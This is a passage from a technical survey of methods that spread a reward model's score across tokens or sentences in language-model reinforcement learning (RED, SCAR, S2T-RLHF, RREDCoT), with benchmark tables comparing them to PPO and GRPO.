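The total is 0.3 below the final score because the prompt itself scores 0.3. The best answer stays the same, since every answer to this prompt loses the same 0.3. If "Yes, whales are fish" has a final score of −1.0, its RED rewards add up to −1.3, and the gap between the two answers is 3.0 whether we compare final scores or totals. The policy does not choose its prompts, so the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount. RUDDER avoids this difference by measuring its first change from zero.

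Li and colleagues also prove that RED does not change the advantage of any token. PPO learns from advantages, so RED would make no difference if PPO's value function were perfect. Any benefit must come from errors in the learned value function, which are largest early in training. Wiewiora's result on shaping suggests that RED works roughly like initializing the value function with the reward model's prefix scores.

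### What RED gained in tests

The first test used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Nectar, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those the same model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Method | Reward-model score | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA | PPO with ABC | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
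| LLaMA | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | PPO with ABC | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues found that ABC scored below plain PPO on both models they tried it on. On LLaMA 3, it finished slightly below the model's score before training, 2.51. They suspect that attention weights do not reflect what drives the score. ABC also scored below PPO in their summarization test, although its inventors had found a small gain on summarization, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup.

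RED optimizes the reward-model score and had the highest one on all three base models, but its answers were clearly better in only three of six comparisons judged by GPT-4. On LLaMA, the margin of wins over losses grew from 2 points to 39. On LLaMA 3 it went from 12.5 to 13, and on Qwen2.5 it fell from 6.5 to 5, because RED's answers both won and lost more often. On the summarization test, the margin grew clearly on LLaMA and Qwen2.5 but not on LLaMA 3.

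A third test combined a reward model for helpfulness with one for harm. RED usually improved at least one of the two scores, but it made answers less safe when used with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt and has no value function. The share of safe answers fell from 44 to 37 percent, while helpfulness rose from 1.33 to 2.27.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the rewards' spread within an answer, and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward. RED still beat ordinary RLHF, which shows that it tolerates errors that average out. A reward model's errors on prefixes may not average out, since the model gives the same prefix the same wrong score every time.

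### Do prefix scores predict the final score?

RED relies on scores for unfinished answers, but the usual training loss compares only finished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give unfinished answers arbitrary scores.

 Raising every mid-answer score by 5, for instance, would leave the training loss exactly as it was.

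Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how bad the problem is in practice. He trained reward models of several sizes on the same preference data and measured how often they scored the preferred answer higher when given the full answers, then when given only the first half of each.

| Base model | Ordinary, full answer | Ordinary, first half | Retrained, first half | Log ratio, first half |
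|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

Most ordinary reward models did no better than chance when scoring half-finished answers. Retrained models did better on the same half-answers, so these did contain usable information. On Llama 3.1, the ordinary model's prefix scores typically differed from its final score by about 3.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 3.7-point lead means a 98 percent chance of being preferred, so errors of this size can obscure any real credit.

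The retraining adds two terms to the preference loss. One penalizes the squared gap between each prefix score and the final score, much like the term that trains RUDDER's early predictions. The other penalizes jumps between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy on full answers stayed about the same. The prefix scores are still not exact forecasts, and they often jump when the answer ends, because the model could add a mistake until then.

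*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), however, found that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model's partial and final scores correlate positively among answers to the same prompt, in a test on 100 prompts. Prefix scores are therefore not always noise, though the correlation may still be too weak to credit single tokens. Models trained to judge the steps of a solution do better. Using one, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that the first third of a solution was enough for a stable ranking.

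It is unclear how much training would benefit from better prefix scores. Nikulkov used a retrained reward model as PPO's value function, which is close to what RED does implicitly. This did not improve quality, as an automatic judge preferred the resulting language model in 33.7 percent of comparisons and the ordinary PPO model in 34.3 percent. However, the least resource-intensive version reduced peak memory by 27 percent and time per step by 19 percent. Nikulkov leaves training on the token rewards themselves to future work.

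### Reading rewards from log-probability ratios

The last column of the table comes from a method that builds token rewards into the model from the start. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) fits preference labels without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than a fixed reference model:

S = β Σ_t ln [π(y_t | x, y_0 … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_0 … y_{t−1})]

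where β is a positive constant. This is an additive decomposition, with one term per token. If training raises the probability of "No" from 0.2 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, that token earns 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07. With an ideal fit, the sum equals the underlying reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt, the same harmless kind of leftover as in RED.

These ratios spread credit better than ordinary reward models but judge full answers less accurately. They were right about half-answers 74 to 80 percent of the time and about full answers 78 to 84 percent of the time, while ordinary reward models were right about full answers 84 to 94 percent of the time. Reinforced Token Optimization, which *ARCA* (2026) describes, trains a model with DPO and then uses its log ratios as token rewards for PPO, so it relies on preference labels throughout.

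Nikulkov also tested the methods on ProcessBench, which asks a model to find errors in worked mathematics solutions. For this test, the training labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, not which answer people preferred. His retrained model scored 44.9, compared with 43.2 for log ratios and 24.7 for attention weights. When retrained the same way on general preference data, the model scored only 23.7, so the training data mattered as much as the method. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps reached 78.3.

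### Shapley values and whole sentences

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a preference-trained score among the parts of an answer. It splits the answer into tokens, phrases or sentences, blanks out different combinations of these parts and scores what remains. Each part receives the average change in score from adding it, taken over all orders of adding the parts.

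If the whale answer is split into "No" and "whales are mammals", the two parts might score 1.1 and 1.2 alone and 2.0 together. "No" then adds 1.1 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its reward is the average, 0.95. The reward for "whales are mammals" is 1.05. Unlike ABC, this method can give a harmful phrase a negative reward. But it relies even more than RED does on the assumption that the reward model can score incomplete text, because text with gaps is further from a finished answer than a prefix is. Cao and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations.

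The final rewards on test data, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | RLHF | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Automatic judges preferred SCAR to ordinary RLHF in 61 percent of summaries and 56 percent of dialogues, and to ABC in 60 and 55 percent. Equal shares hurt in dialogue here, although Chan and colleagues had found that they helped. The two papers measured reward at different points, so this may not be a contradiction, but it does make equal shares look less dependable. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, so SCAR uses an approximation whose cost grows with the square. Even so, crediting single tokens gave less reward per hour of computing than ABC, and only phrases made the method worthwhile. (In *ShapE-GRPO*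 (2026), Shapley values divide credit among several candidate answers instead of among the parts of one.)

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether single tokens should get credit. They argue that people judge whole claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy score more finely mostly magnifies the noise. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the score of the complete answer changes, which avoids scoring unfinished text. It then divides the score among the sentences, and each sentence's share among its tokens.

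An automatic judge preferred the answers of a 9-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those from ordinary RLHF by 53 to 36.5 percent, and to those from SCAR by about 48 to 43 percent. As Chen and colleagues had predicted, training on token credit alone was less stable at high learning rates. But the full method beat the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by 7, so these results don't show that sentence credit produces better answers than token credit.

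A newer group of methods uses gradients, which estimate how the score would change if a token were different. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) combines these gradients with the direction in which training is about to move the language model. When used to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method beat RED on the reward model's score and on three chat benchmarks.

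### Answers that a program can check

All the training methods described so far depend on a preference-trained reward model. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program can check the final answer instead. The usual algorithm for these tasks is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit and has no value function that redistribution could improve.

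*RREDCoT* adds RUDDER's redistribution rule to GRPO. It cuts the model's reasoning into segments and, after each one, computes the probability that the model would now give the reference answer and the probability that it would now write the reference solution. The change in their sum determines the segment's share of the credit. A segment that starts a valid solution unlike the reference may therefore get too little credit.

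The shares must add up to 1 to preserve the return. In the main experiment, however, each segment's change is divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. If the changes are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, that sum is 1, so the shares equal the changes and add up to 0.6. The return is therefore guaranteed to be preserved only when no segment has negative credit.

Training started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives the share of correct answers:

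| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests, but by small margins. The two AIME exams each year have only 30 questions in total, so even the largest gain there is fewer than two questions. RREDCoT also took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute to train, and the comparison does not show what GRPO would have achieved with the same amount.

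Larger gains may be possible when a model can judge individual steps. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the gradients of such a model to divide each step's reward among the step's tokens. This division accounted for 3.2 points of the total 5.8-point gain, and the step scores accounted for the rest.

In dialogue, the natural unit of credit is a turn. SOTOPIA-RL and SAVOIR divide a language model judge's rating of a conversation among its utterances. Such ratings can be unreliable. Kang and colleagues found that 36 percent of conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the goal did not lead to a valid, properly agreed plan. Their method redistributes a reward that depends mostly on whether a program accepts the plan, although a judge still supplies a fifth of it. It succeeded on only five more of the 240 test tasks than GRPO. Both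 methods trained on the same number of conversations, but GRPO's came from half as many scenarios, so more varied training data may explain part of the difference.
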